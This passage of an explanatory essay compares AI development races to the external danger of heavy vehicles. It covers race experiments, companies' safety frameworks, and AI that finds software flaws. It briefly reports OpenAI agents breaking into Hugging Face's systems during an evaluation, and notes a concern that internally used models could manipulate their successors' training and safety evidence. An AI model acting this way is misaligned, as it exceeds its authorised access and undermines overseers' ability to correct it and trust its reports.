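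Players can also change their choices during the race, so a player who is always safe is easy to exploit. A rival who is unsafe once and safe afterwards wins by half a step at little risk. At 90 percent, though, the loser can score more than the winner. If one player is always unsafe and the other starts with a safe choice and then copies the first, the second player stays half a step behind and never risks a setback. That player averages about 17 points, while the winner averages 12.

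Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people in the 90 percent group would choose unsafe development less often than people in the 60 percent group. But both groups chose it about 56 percent of the time. People's willingness to take risks, measured in a separate gambling task, didn't predict their choices either. People in the 10 percent group chose unsafe development 64 percent of the time. But the researchers added that group later, and 69 percent of its members were South African, compared with 23 percent of the 60 percent group. The gap is no longer statistically significant after adjusting for differences in participants' backgrounds.

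The strongest pattern was that players were more likely to choose unsafe development after a rival had done so. The odds were 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on which other factors the analysis included. Some of this may be because some pairs were more reckless than others throughout. In an analysis that allows for such differences, the odds were about 1.3 times as high, and the result fell just short of statistical significance.

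The evidence that people took more risks when they fell behind is weaker than the study's title suggests. When both players had chosen safe development in the previous round, each step behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. That result is barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. After players had chosen unsafe development themselves, the pattern seems to reverse, and those who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose it again. The researchers found these patterns by exploring the data after their predictions had failed, so another experiment would need to confirm them.

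Every participant also had a rival, so the study can't show how much competition increased the risk-taking. Two unsafe players earn 2 points each in a round, while two safe players earn 1 each, so the game rewards unsafe development even without the prize. Someone playing alone might also choose it often. Still, people in the 90 percent group kept choosing it more than half the time, even though two players who were always unsafe would average 7 points each instead of 59.

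### Language models in the same game

Researchers have also had language models play the game. *Humans Are More Diverse* compares 340 of the human players with seven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each model played 30 races against a copy of itself, which gave 60 players per model.

Over the first five rounds, the share of unsafe choices ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. It was 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5, and 54 percent for GPT-5.4-nano, which was close to the human average of 56 percent. Claude Opus 5 chose unsafe development in almost every round at the lowest risk level and in almost none at the highest. Since its overall rate was one in three, it was probably mostly safe at the middle level too. Its choices fit the payoffs much better than the human choices did.

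People also differed from one another much more than copies of the same model did. The researchers sorted the players' choices into eleven common patterns and found all eleven among the people, but only two among the copies of Claude Opus 5.

Changing a one-sentence description of a fictional executive's attitude to risk from very cautious to very bold raised the share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's measured attitudes to risk had made almost no difference to how they played. The models may have been following the description as an instruction, so their choices are weak evidence of any stable preference.

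It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. In a test of 685 questions, a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules 97 percent of the time but correctly updated the state of the race only 22 percent of the time. The test did not include the seven models in the main comparison, which may have done better.

In races with three to five players, adding competitors didn't consistently increase unsafe development. GPT-5-nano chose it 16 percent of the time with three players, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five. GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84 and 87 percent. Adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of more competition.

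These results come from chatbots playing for imaginary points, so they can't be used to predict how AI companies will behave. They do show that the payoffs alone don't determine how players act in a race. GPT-5-nano was mostly safe even though unsafe development earns more points at the lowest risk level, and other models took many more risks in the same game.

### How these races differ from the road

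The models and the game involve different kinds of risk, and none of them matches the case of heavy vehicles.

| | What taking a risk gains | Who suffers if it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | A better chance of building AI first | Every team |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | A better chance of reaching AGI first | Every company, even one that stayed out |
| Fernández Domingos and Han | Faster progress and more points | Only the winner |
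| Buying a heavier vehicle | Protection in a crash | People in other vehicles and on foot |

In the experiment, the risk of a setback falls only on the player who makes the unsafe choice. That choice can make the other player lose points or the prize, as competition usually does, but it doesn't put them in danger. Players still chose unsafe development more than half the time. A race can therefore be risky even when all the danger falls on the people who choose it, and in that case there is no danger to others to charge for.

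In Armstrong's model, a disaster can harm both teams, but the winner, which causes it, may bear most of the harm. With enmity of 0.5, a disaster lowers the winner's payoff by 1 and the rival's by 0.5, compared with a success, so the winner bears two-thirds of the harm to the two teams. With enmity of 1, the rival has nothing left to lose and the winner bears all of it. Yet disaster is most likely at this level of enmity, with an 80 percent chance for a lead of 0.2. The danger in that case comes entirely from the contest to win. Gan treats the contest and the harm to rivals as separate reasons for racing, with impatience as a third. With heavy vehicles, harm to others is the main problem, and there is no prize for buying the heaviest one.

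Armstrong and colleagues count only the teams in those fractions, not the rest of humanity, and the experiment also leaves out bystanders. Pedestrians suffer a large part of the harm from vehicles, and a serious AI disaster would mostly hurt people who don't work for an AI company. Counting those people would make the harm to others far larger than a third.

In Armstrong's model, extra capability makes the leading team safer, because a team with a bigger lead can take more precautions, whereas extra weight makes a vehicle more dangerous to others. If a charge on capability reduced the lead from 0.4 to 0.2 while enmity stayed at 0.5, the chance of disaster would rise from 20 to 60 percent. The closest equivalent of extra weight in this model is a missing precaution. Capability is more like weight if more capable systems are harder to control, a possibility the model leaves out.

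In Armstrong's model, only the winner's precautions matter, whereas the harm in a crash depends on both vehicles. The same pickup is a greater danger to a small car than to another pickup. The models have no equivalent of this effect, known as crash compatibility. An equivalent would be a powerful AI system that does little harm to well-protected computers and a great deal to poorly protected ones.

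The race in Armstrong's model also happens only once, so a team gets no second try after a disaster. Researchers have no earlier disasters from which to estimate the risk. Road deaths, by contrast, happen every day, so a government can set a fee, count the deaths and adjust the fee later.

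## Whether real developers face this choice

In the example of the two drivers, each did better with a heavy car whatever the other bought. Some AI companies describe their own position similarly. They argue that if they keep a safeguard that a rival skips, they may lose their place at the frontier without making the world much safer. They have allowed for this case in their safety frameworks, the published policies that set out the tests and safeguards a developer requires before training or releasing a model. But in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic delayed or withheld powerful models without waiting for their rivals to do the same.

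### Exceptions for careless rivals

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of dangerous capability. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development. If another frontier developer builds or releases such a model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI writes, "we could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". It reasons that the rival would already have raised the risk to the world and limited how much OpenAI's own safeguards could lower it.

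OpenAI's conditions require it to rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change. It must also stay more protective than the rival and share information to support that claim. OpenAI says this is meant to avoid a race to the bottom. Having to stay more protective limits how far OpenAI can follow a careless rival, but its minimum level of protection still depends on the rival's.

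*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the research group GovAI, traces how Anthropic's exception has grown. In 2023, Anthropic would have loosened its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and after consulting governments. From October 2024, it allowed itself to lower safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent protection. It argued that the added risk would be small, and said it would press the US government to act.

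Anthropic's main public commitment through 2025, set out in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), was not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quoted an executive as saying it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reported that the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

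Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version of July 8, 2026) now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic does not promise to follow the recommendations alone, and it gives the reason as a "collective action problem". If one developer paused while others continued, Anthropic argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research.

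Anthropic makes two promises to delay that depend on its rivals. Both concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers or double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay as needed to match them. If a close rival is careless, Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider" a pause.

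The first promise resembles the strategy of the leader in Armstrong's model, who takes every precaution only when far enough ahead. The second would suit a company willing to hold back if it were sure the others would too.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) includes a less formal version of the same idea. When Google DeepMind decides whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable for a release, it considers the capabilities and safeguards of other public models. If those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, it reasons that its own release probably adds little risk. Unlike OpenAI, it does not make this reasoning conditional on staying safer than the rival.

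None of the three companies seems to have announced that it relaxed a safeguard because of a rival. Anthropic wrote in July 2026 that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen". It also kept all its existing safeguards when it rewrote its policy, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. OpenAI's posts about its most dangerous model that summer mention no adjustment. Outsiders would find it harder to tell whether Google DeepMind had relaxed a safeguard for this reason, because the comparison with rivals is one of several considerations in an ordinary release decision.

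Anthropic did give up a promise about the future, though, before the feared situation had occurred. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. In a race, a promise to pause matters partly because rivals can count on it, so dropping it may do harm even if no safeguard changes.

### Whether a second careless model adds danger

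The exceptions depend on marginal risk, meaning the risk that one more poorly protected model adds to what is already there. This argument would fail on the road, because the presence of other pickups doesn't make being hit by one any less harmful. By Anderson and Auffhammer's estimates, each heavy vehicle adds about the same danger however many there already are. Williams and colleagues similarly find it hard to imagine an aviation regulator letting an airline cut safety because a competitor had killed more people.

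The argument works better for some uses of AI than for others. A terrorist who wants help with a weapon needs only one model that will provide it, so if a capable model with weak safeguards is already available, strong safeguards on a second model may do little to stop him.

Accidents are more like road crashes. As an invented example, suppose two chatbots have 100 million users each. With strong safeguards, bad medical advice seriously harms one user in a million each year, and with weak ones it harms ten in a million. If one company has weak safeguards, 1,100 people are harmed a year, and if both do, 2,000 are. Williams and colleagues give bad health advice as an example of a risk that grows with the number of users. They add that people may be able to combine two models to do more harm than they could with either alone.

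OpenAI's framework covers only severe harms, so the chatbot example is mostly outside it. A company may also misjudge its rival. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections while it was still working out whether the model needed them. If a company can be that unsure about its own model, it will know even less about a competitor's, particularly since some safeguards are secret. It could lower its own safeguards because it wrongly believes a rival's are weak.

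Small mistakes of this kind could add up. Williams and colleagues counted at least six companies whose frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors. One careless release might lead several of them to relax their safeguards at once, or each might accept a small increase in risk that becomes the next company's starting point.

### Companies that slowed down anyway

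In April 2026, Anthropic published a 244-page report on Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to release to the public. According to *The Deferral Trap*, a publication on a University of Maryland website, the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic gave it only to selected partners, to let them strengthen their defenses before others had similar models.

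OpenAI slowed its training as well as a release. That summer, during a security evaluation, its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in its upcoming model, Astra. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

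OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company stopped reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It also reports that the new monitoring used roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the models being monitored. The large run restarted on August 28, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which also confirmed that Astra was Critical. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) said this might be the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber risks.

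Anthropic was not slowing development broadly at the time, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). So OpenAI accepted a delay that a close competitor did not, which is hard to reconcile with a game in which slowing down is always the worse choice. Part of the explanation may be that much of the danger was to OpenAI itself, since another break-in could have damaged its reputation and computers. The delay was also short. A company can accept losing a few weeks if it has a small lead or expects to catch up, so the delay doesn't tell us whether OpenAI would accept losing a year.

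Withholding a model is a still weaker sign of restraint, because the developer can keep using it. Anthropic had no plans to release the model it called Model 2, but its staff used it heavily for coding and generating data. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to release. Keeping such a model private protects the public from people who would misuse it, but using it internally may still help the company build the next model faster.

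A company that withholds its strongest model can still run some of the risks of building it by using it internally. Anthropic notes in its 2026 policy that AI systems used extensively inside major AI companies might be able to manipulate how their successors are trained, as well as the evidence about whether they are safe.

### When racing hurts the racer

In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, the researcher Katja Grace (2026) doubts that developers gain from racing at all. She distinguishes what people are doing from what is in their interest. In her example, chess champions may be playing chess as hard as they can, but they aren't in a chess tournament if all the prizes are for checkers. She compares AI developers to cities hurrying to pull wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do. Nobody knows whether a given horse contains treasure or soldiers, so it isn't obviously wise to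 want the biggest one first.

In an earlier essay in TIME, she wrote that the winner of an AI race may be advanced AI itself. She also listed some of the facts that determine whether speeding up is worthwhile, including how much a slower pace would improve safety and how much the danger rises when another party speeds up. An invented example shows how much depends on that last fact.

Suppose a rival is racing and won't stop, with a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. A company that holds back wins nothing. If it joins the race, both hurry more and the chance of catastrophe rises to 20 percent. If there is no catastrophe, the company has an even chance of a prize worth 100. Joining therefore brings an expected prize of 0.8 × 0.5 × 100 = 40, but it adds 10 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe. If a catastrophe would cost the company L, joining pays only if

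40 > 0.1 × L,

or in other words if L is less than 400. The answer changes a lot if the second company adds less danger.

| How much joining adds to the chance of catastrophe | Joining pays if a catastrophe would cost the company less than |
|---|---|
| 10 percentage points | 400 |
| 1 percentage point | 4,450 |
| Nothing | Any amount |

The last row is the case Tan describes, in which a rival would cause the same ruin even if the company stayed out. Grace's argument applies when joining the race makes ruin more likely and the company would lose far more from ruin than it could gain by joining.

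The private rewards are a serious objection to Grace's argument. A company's shareholders can lose only what they invested. If the company is worth less than the prize, a catastrophe costs them less than 100 in money, and joining is the better choice financially in every row. Grace is right about selfish interest only if the decision-makers count their own lives and families as well as their shares. Executives presumably do, but they may also care greatly about fame or a place in history. A bad prize doesn't by itself stop a race, as Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found for markets above a critical size.

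Another reply is that a less careful rival would lead if the company stayed out. If the company really is more careful, joining the race might lower the chance of catastrophe, and even someone who cared only about humanity would join. Anthropic's reason for dropping its pause depends partly on this argument. In TIME, Grace answers it by comparing the race to a crowd on thin ice, with riches on the far shore. One person knows that sprinting may break the ice but thinks, "I bet I can sprint more carefully than Bob". If Bob thinks the same, at least one of them is wrong, and a second runner adds weight to the ice however carefully he runs.

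People also disagree about how large the danger is. Grace surveyed more than 550 AI researchers in 2022, and nearly half gave at least a 10 percent chance that high-level machine intelligence, if built, would have extremely bad effects such as human extinction. The rest gave a lower chance. Someone who puts it at one in 10,000 has little selfish reason to slow down. That estimate may be wrong, but deciding not to slow down because of it would not be an error in reasoning.

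### Whether there is a race with China

Grace's argument should carry more weight with governments than with shareholders, because a catastrophe could destroy the country a government is trying to protect. But American officials have mostly argued the opposite. Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't fully share human goals.

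The Lawfare article *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) objects to the idea of a finish line and also argues that a lead doesn't last. Google published the design behind modern language models in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but the release showed that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. Chinese developers have also trained models on the answers of American ones. Anthropic documented more than 16 million exchanges used this way, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

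If knowledge spreads this easily, the United States speeds up China by going faster. The same reasoning weakens Anthropic's case against pausing alone, which assumes that other developers would carry on and set the pace. If those developers depend on copying the leader, a pause by the leader would slow them somewhat too. The effect would be smaller if several companies were tied for the lead.

Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that some technological leads have lasted for decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the most advanced chips. They think AI is different because it spreads through papers, products and people who change jobs, while those technologies depend on factories and know-how that are hard to copy. They also accept that an American lead is worth having.

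Arbel and Tokson's argument is weakest on AI that improves itself. A system that can speed up its own development might turn a small lead into a lasting one. They expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to prevent this. But three months after their article, Axios reported that Anthropic was seeing signs of acceleration in its models' ability to automate research. A developer can also keep such a model inside the company, where rivals can't learn from its answers. A lasting lead therefore looks more plausible than the history of copying suggests. This raises the reward for racing but doesn't make racing safer.

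Belief in a race may also help create one. Each country can take the other's investment as a sign of hostile intent and invest more in response. Arbel and Tokson call this a "hyperstition", a belief that comes true because people act on it. A government that raced for this reason would be wrong to assume that nothing could have stopped its rival from racing, even though the rival really was racing.

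### Racing by mistake

Drivers can make a similar mistake. The IIHS study found that above about 4,000 pounds, extra weight does little or nothing to protect a vehicle's own driver. Clear information might therefore change the mind of someone who buys an even heavier pickup purely for protection. A buyer who needs the pickup to tow a boat already gets what she wants, so she needs a reason to take account of the people she endangers. Accurate information could even make matters worse for others if the buyer of a very light car learned from it that more weight would protect her.

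The same distinction applies to the company in the invented example. Suppose it would lose 1,000 in a catastrophe, and joining the race really adds 10 percentage points to the danger. It loses 100 on average by holding back and 160 by joining. If it wrongly believes that joining adds only 1 point, it expects to lose only about 66 by joining, so it joins. Correcting that belief would stop it without a fee or penalty. Research that measures the danger would help, and so would outside tests that the company trusts.

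Now suppose the company would lose only 200 in a catastrophe, but everyone else would lose 100,000. The company loses 20 on average by holding back and breaks even by joining, so joining leaves it 20 better off and everyone else 10,000 worse off on average. The company may fully understand this, so more research on the danger won't change its decision unless it cares about those people. Otherwise, someone has to change what it gains or loses. In this example, any penalty above 20 for joining would be enough.

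A company can also understand the danger and still race because it doubts that its rivals will hold back. Such a company needs assurance that they are doing so, and a penalty may be unnecessary. Company leaders' calls in 2026 for a joint slowdown suggest that some of them see the problem this way, as does Anthropic's promise to match competitors that have strong safety measures.

That promise applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence about every competitor that has, or will soon have, a highly capable model. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to document their safety evidence before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Such documents could provide some of that evidence if outsiders could check them. But a single competitor could keep Anthropic's promise from taking effect by refusing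 to share its evidence.

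## AI that finds software flaws: protection for some, exposure for others

The AI capability most like vehicle weight is probably the ability to find security flaws in software. A bank with this ability can repair its systems before anyone breaks in. Once criminals have it too, anyone who hasn't repaired their systems is in more danger. Developers may also create this ability without trying to. Anthropic did not explicitly train Claude Mythos Preview, the model it withheld from the public in April 2026, to exploit flaws. The skill came from general improvements in coding and reasoning, which also made the model better at fixing them.

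A heavy pickup endangers other people whenever it is on the road, but a bank that uses AI to find and repair flaws in its own software doesn't endanger anyone, except perhaps by sending attackers to easier targets. Most of the danger comes from attackers getting the same ability. An AI developer can therefore try to sell the ability to defenders and keep it from attackers, while a truck dealer can't separate the protection a truck gives from the danger it creates.

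### Who got access first

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named 11 outside organizations that would use Mythos Preview first, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic reasoned that many people depend on these organizations' code, and that similar models would soon reach people less committed to using them safely. It offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to groups that secure open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain.

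The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. By late May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla repaired 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

*Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an essay on security expert Bruce Schneier's website, accepts that Anthropic was trying to act responsibly but argues that fifty companies cannot replace "the distributed expertise of the entire research community". An attacker who knows medical devices or industrial controls well could use a model like Mythos to find flaws that Anthropic's engineers wouldn't know how to look for. The essay therefore calls for structured access for academics and specialists in such fields.

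Anthropic partly met this objection in June 2026 by adding about 150 organizations to Project Glasswing, some of them in power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. That is a sensible standard when access is scarce, but it leaves out a rural hospital or a small town's water utility unless one of their suppliers takes part. Anthropic had about 200 partners, but thought that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the best tools.

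Anthropic also didn't control access alone. In June, the US government invoked national security and ordered it to suspend foreign nationals' access to two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic had made Fable 5 for the public by blocking cyber work that could help attackers as well as defenders. Fortune (2026) reported on June 27 that Anthropic had won approval to restore some access to Mythos 5. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government lifted its restrictions days later, about three weeks after imposing them. A defender outside the United States could therefore lose the tool because of a dispute it had no part in.

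In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) described a way to help more organizations without letting them direct the model. A customer submits its own code, and Mythos scans it and returns a list of flaws and suggested repairs. The customer cannot ask for an attack. Like the redesigned front ends of SUVs, this is meant to reduce the danger to others while keeping most of the protection. The approach depends on customers owning the code they submit, because a list of flaws in someone else's code would help an attacker.

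By late November, vetted organizations could apply to use Mythos 5.2. Everyone else could use Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model with safeguards that block or limit risky work, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

### How long the head start lasted

In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI was close behind, and Sobhan reports that it had also been asked to limit a new model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners. By November, Anthropic was comparing Mythos 5.2 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber. Mythos scored 76 percent on a cybersecurity test and GPT-6 Cyber 61 percent, but the two models did different tasks, so the gap may not mean much.

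The Chinese company Z.ai released its model GLM-5.3 with open weights, so anyone can download it and run it on their own computers, and Z.ai can't choose who uses it or take it back. Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 was about as good at cybersecurity as the best closed models had been 6 to 7 months earlier. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert thinks it reached the level of Mythos Preview (*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, October 30, 2026). Anthropic's first partners therefore had a head start of roughly half a year. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI could have extended it by being stricter with its own customers.

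### When the danger is greatest

In White's invented town, crashes cost the most when 40 percent of the vehicles were heavy, and much less when nearly all were. A similar invented example can test whether software follows the same pattern. Suppose 1,000 organizations each have 10 serious flaws. Attackers without the AI can find 1 flaw in 10, and attackers with it can find them all. An organization that uses the AI repairs 9 of its 10 flaws. The table shows how many flaws attackers could use.

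| Organizations that have made repairs | Attackers lack the AI | Attackers have the AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Half | 550 | 5,500 |
| All | 100 | 1,000 |

The danger jumps when attackers get the AI and then falls with every repair, rather than peaking when half the organizations have it. This differs from White's pattern because a heavy vehicle protects its occupants and endangers others at the same time, while attackers and defenders are mostly different people who may get the AI at different times.

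Restricted access therefore has a benefit. If half the organizations make repairs before attackers catch up, the total number of usable flaws rises to 5,500 instead of 10,000. But each organization in the other half still goes from 1 usable flaw to 10, as it would have if nobody had gone first.

Even when everyone has the AI and has used it, the total is 1,000, the same as at the start. If organizations could repair 99 percent of their flaws, it would fall to 100. If they could repair only half, it would be 5,000. Universal access is therefore not enough to make people safer unless organizations also repair enough of their flaws.

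The AI also becomes more valuable to each organization once attackers have it, because it then removes 9 usable flaws instead of 0.9. This is the stronger kind of arms race, and Duong and Scott found very little evidence of it among car buyers. Anthropic sells access to its models, so it can profit from the added demand, although it has given some of the help away.

### Whether defenders come out ahead

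The optimists have some historical support. Anthropic's security researchers compare Mythos to fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of unusual inputs to see whether it fails. People worried that fuzzers would help attackers find flaws faster. Fuzzers did help attackers, but they also became a standard part of defense. Developers can now use AI to check new code before they release it, so attackers may eventually have far fewer flaws to find.

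Lambert thinks open-weight models help balance attack and defense, presumably because defenders without access to Mythos can use them too. Earlier in the fall, he wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked in April. When he wrote this, GLM-5.3 had been out for more than a month, and he saw little public evidence of harm. A wave of critical flaw disclosures followed, which some people called Black October. By the end of October he still largely held his view, but he was nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word.

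The quiet weeks after GLM-5.3's release could mean that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger, or that its partners had used their head start well. The wave of disclosures is also ambiguous, since people often disclose a flaw because they have just repaired it.

Repairs are the weakest part of the optimists' case. By late May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source projects, who had repaired 75. It expected many more repairs soon because most of the reports were recent, but some maintainers had asked it to slow its reporting. By November 2, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws of all kinds in 680 projects and knew of repairs for 629, or 12 percent. The true share is probably somewhat higher, since maintainers don't announce every repair, but it would still be far below the 90 percent in the invented example.

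Many flaws took a long time to reach the maintainers. VulnCheck, a security company, pointed out earlier that Anthropic had by then reported less than 10 percent of its findings. Maintainers had already fixed 18 of the flaws by the time Anthropic told them. Anthropic attributes the delay to having people check each finding, which spares volunteers from sorting through false alarms.

Companies that fix their own code have moved much faster. In three weeks, Anthropic's business customers used a publicly available Claude model to repair more than 2,100 flaws. The model was weaker than Mythos, but these companies had paid staff and didn't need to persuade a volunteer to make the change. So access to the strongest AI may matter less than having people who can act on what it finds.

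A repair protects users only after they install it, and attackers can use a published repair to find the flaw. Lee (2026) showed in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.3 could turn published repairs to Firefox into working attacks before users had received the update. According to CyberScoop, a joint report by three security organizations concluded that organizations are "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term because attackers can move faster than defenders can make repairs.

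People harmed by a slow fix to a software flaw often have no say in the delay, much as pedestrians have no say in the weight of the vehicles around them. A hospital's patients don't decide when it updates its computers, and the hospital may have to wait for the company that made its scanner to supply a fix.

### Proofs for code that everyone shares

In October 2026, Anthropic announced a project that tries to remove software flaws for everyone at once. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) describes Anthropic's work with Theorem, a company that specializes in formal verification. Formal verification means writing a mathematical proof that a program has a certain property, in a form that a computer can check. Claude wrote such proofs for 123 open-source libraries, code that many other programs reuse. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines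 of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software with fuzzers.

Fuzzers can try millions of inputs and still miss the one that triggers a bug. Automated tests ran a faulty line in the video program FFmpeg five million times without catching the flaw, which Mythos Preview later found. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) describes a project that turned existing fuzz tests into precise statements, which Claude then proved. A proof covers every input, up to 64 megabytes in this case. The project also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared repairs.

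A proven library has no flaws of a certain kind for attackers to find, so it protects its users without endangering anyone else, unlike extra weight in a pickup. It also protects people who could never have gotten access to Mythos. If all 1,000 organizations in the invented example had the same flaw because they used the same library, a single repair to that library would remove the flaw from each one that installed it.

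However, such a proof may have no buyer. Suppose it costs $50,000 and saves each of 1,000 users $200. Together they would save $200,000, but no single user would buy it. Most of the benefit would go to people other than the buyer, which is the reverse of an external cost and suggests a subsidy instead of a charge. Anthropic's Defender Advantage Fund, announced in August, is a private subsidy of this kind. It offers $35 million in credits for open-source security, including work to make projects resistant to whole classes of attack.

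The October proofs rule out only errors in how a program uses the computer's memory. A program with no memory errors could still send a password to the wrong person. The proofs also apply only to code prepared for a chip design called RISC-V, while most phones and laptops use other designs. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is very optimistic about formal verification but warns that verified systems can still have bugs, and that people mean many different things by "formally verified".

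Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that with AI writing the proofs for formal verification, security may no longer depend on racing to fix the next flaw. That seems plausible for new software and for the most widely used libraries. Old software is harder to protect this way because someone has to replace it. A hospital scanner that runs an old copy of a library gets no protection from a proof about the new one. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* recommends verifying small, widely used pieces of code and making concrete plans for people to adopt them.

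## Whether liability and insurance restrain the risk

If courts made drivers and AI developers pay for all the harm they do to others, there would be no need for a fee on vehicle weight or a charge on AI. Courts make drivers of heavy vehicles pay for far less than all the harm they do. They might recover more of it from AI developers, which can pay for much larger accidents than drivers can, but the worst accidents would do more harm than any company or insurer could pay for.

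### Why drivers don't pay for the danger of weight

In most American states, someone hurt in a crash can collect from the other driver only by showing that the driver was negligent, meaning less careful than a reasonable person would be. Buying a three-ton pickup isn't negligent in the way that speeding is. White points out that a heavy vehicle does more damage than a light one driven with the same care, so its driver should have to take more care to avoid liability. Courts could, for example, expect drivers of heavy vehicles to stay 10 miles per hour below the speed limit, but in practice they hold everyone to the same standard. A careful driver also owes nothing for driving a lot, though every mile puts other people at some risk.

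Other states have no-fault systems, in which people hurt in a crash generally claim from their own insurer, whoever caused it. White counted 15 such states in 1995, some of which mixed the two systems. Owners of small cars do badly under no-fault because they suffer more damage and bear the cost themselves. This disadvantage is smaller for deaths, since no-fault states generally still let families sue over them.

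Most drivers are judgment-proof, meaning that if they negligently killed someone, they couldn't pay the damages a court could award. Anderson and Auffhammer use a value of $5.8 million for a life and note that only 7 percent of American families had wealth of more than $1 million in 2001. Insurance could cover the damages if states required enough of it, but in 2010, 44 states required $25,000 or less for each injured person, and Florida and New Hampshire required no injury liability cover at all. Some states have since raised their minimums. In 2025, California went from $15,000 to $30,000, and Virginia and North Carolina went to $50,000, which is still less than 1 percent of the value of a life.

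Such low limits give insurers almost no reason to charge more for heavier vehicles. By Anderson and Auffhammer's numbers, an extra 663 pounds does about $154 of harm a year to people in other vehicles. If the insurer pays at most $25,000 for a death instead of $5.8 million, that harm costs it about 67 cents a year, even if its customer is always liable. With a $300,000 limit, it costs the insurer $8 a year.

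In 2002, insurers differed in how they priced liability cover for heavy vehicles. White reports that State Farm charged the same whatever the vehicle. In Missouri, GE Auto Insurance charged owners of pickups and SUVs less than owners of cars, while some other companies charged them more. Up to 30 percent of drivers in some states had no insurance, so other people bought extra cover in case an uninsured driver hit them. That cover cost more for light vehicles, which slightly raised the cost of choosing one.

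Liability works better for injuries than for deaths. The National Safety Council put the cost of an incapacitating injury at $214,000, which many drivers' policies could plausibly cover. Anderson and Auffhammer left injuries out of their cost totals partly for this reason. White suggests requiring more insurance, enforcing the requirement and ending no-fault rules. These reforms would help, but a $1 million policy would still cover less than a fifth of the cost of a death.

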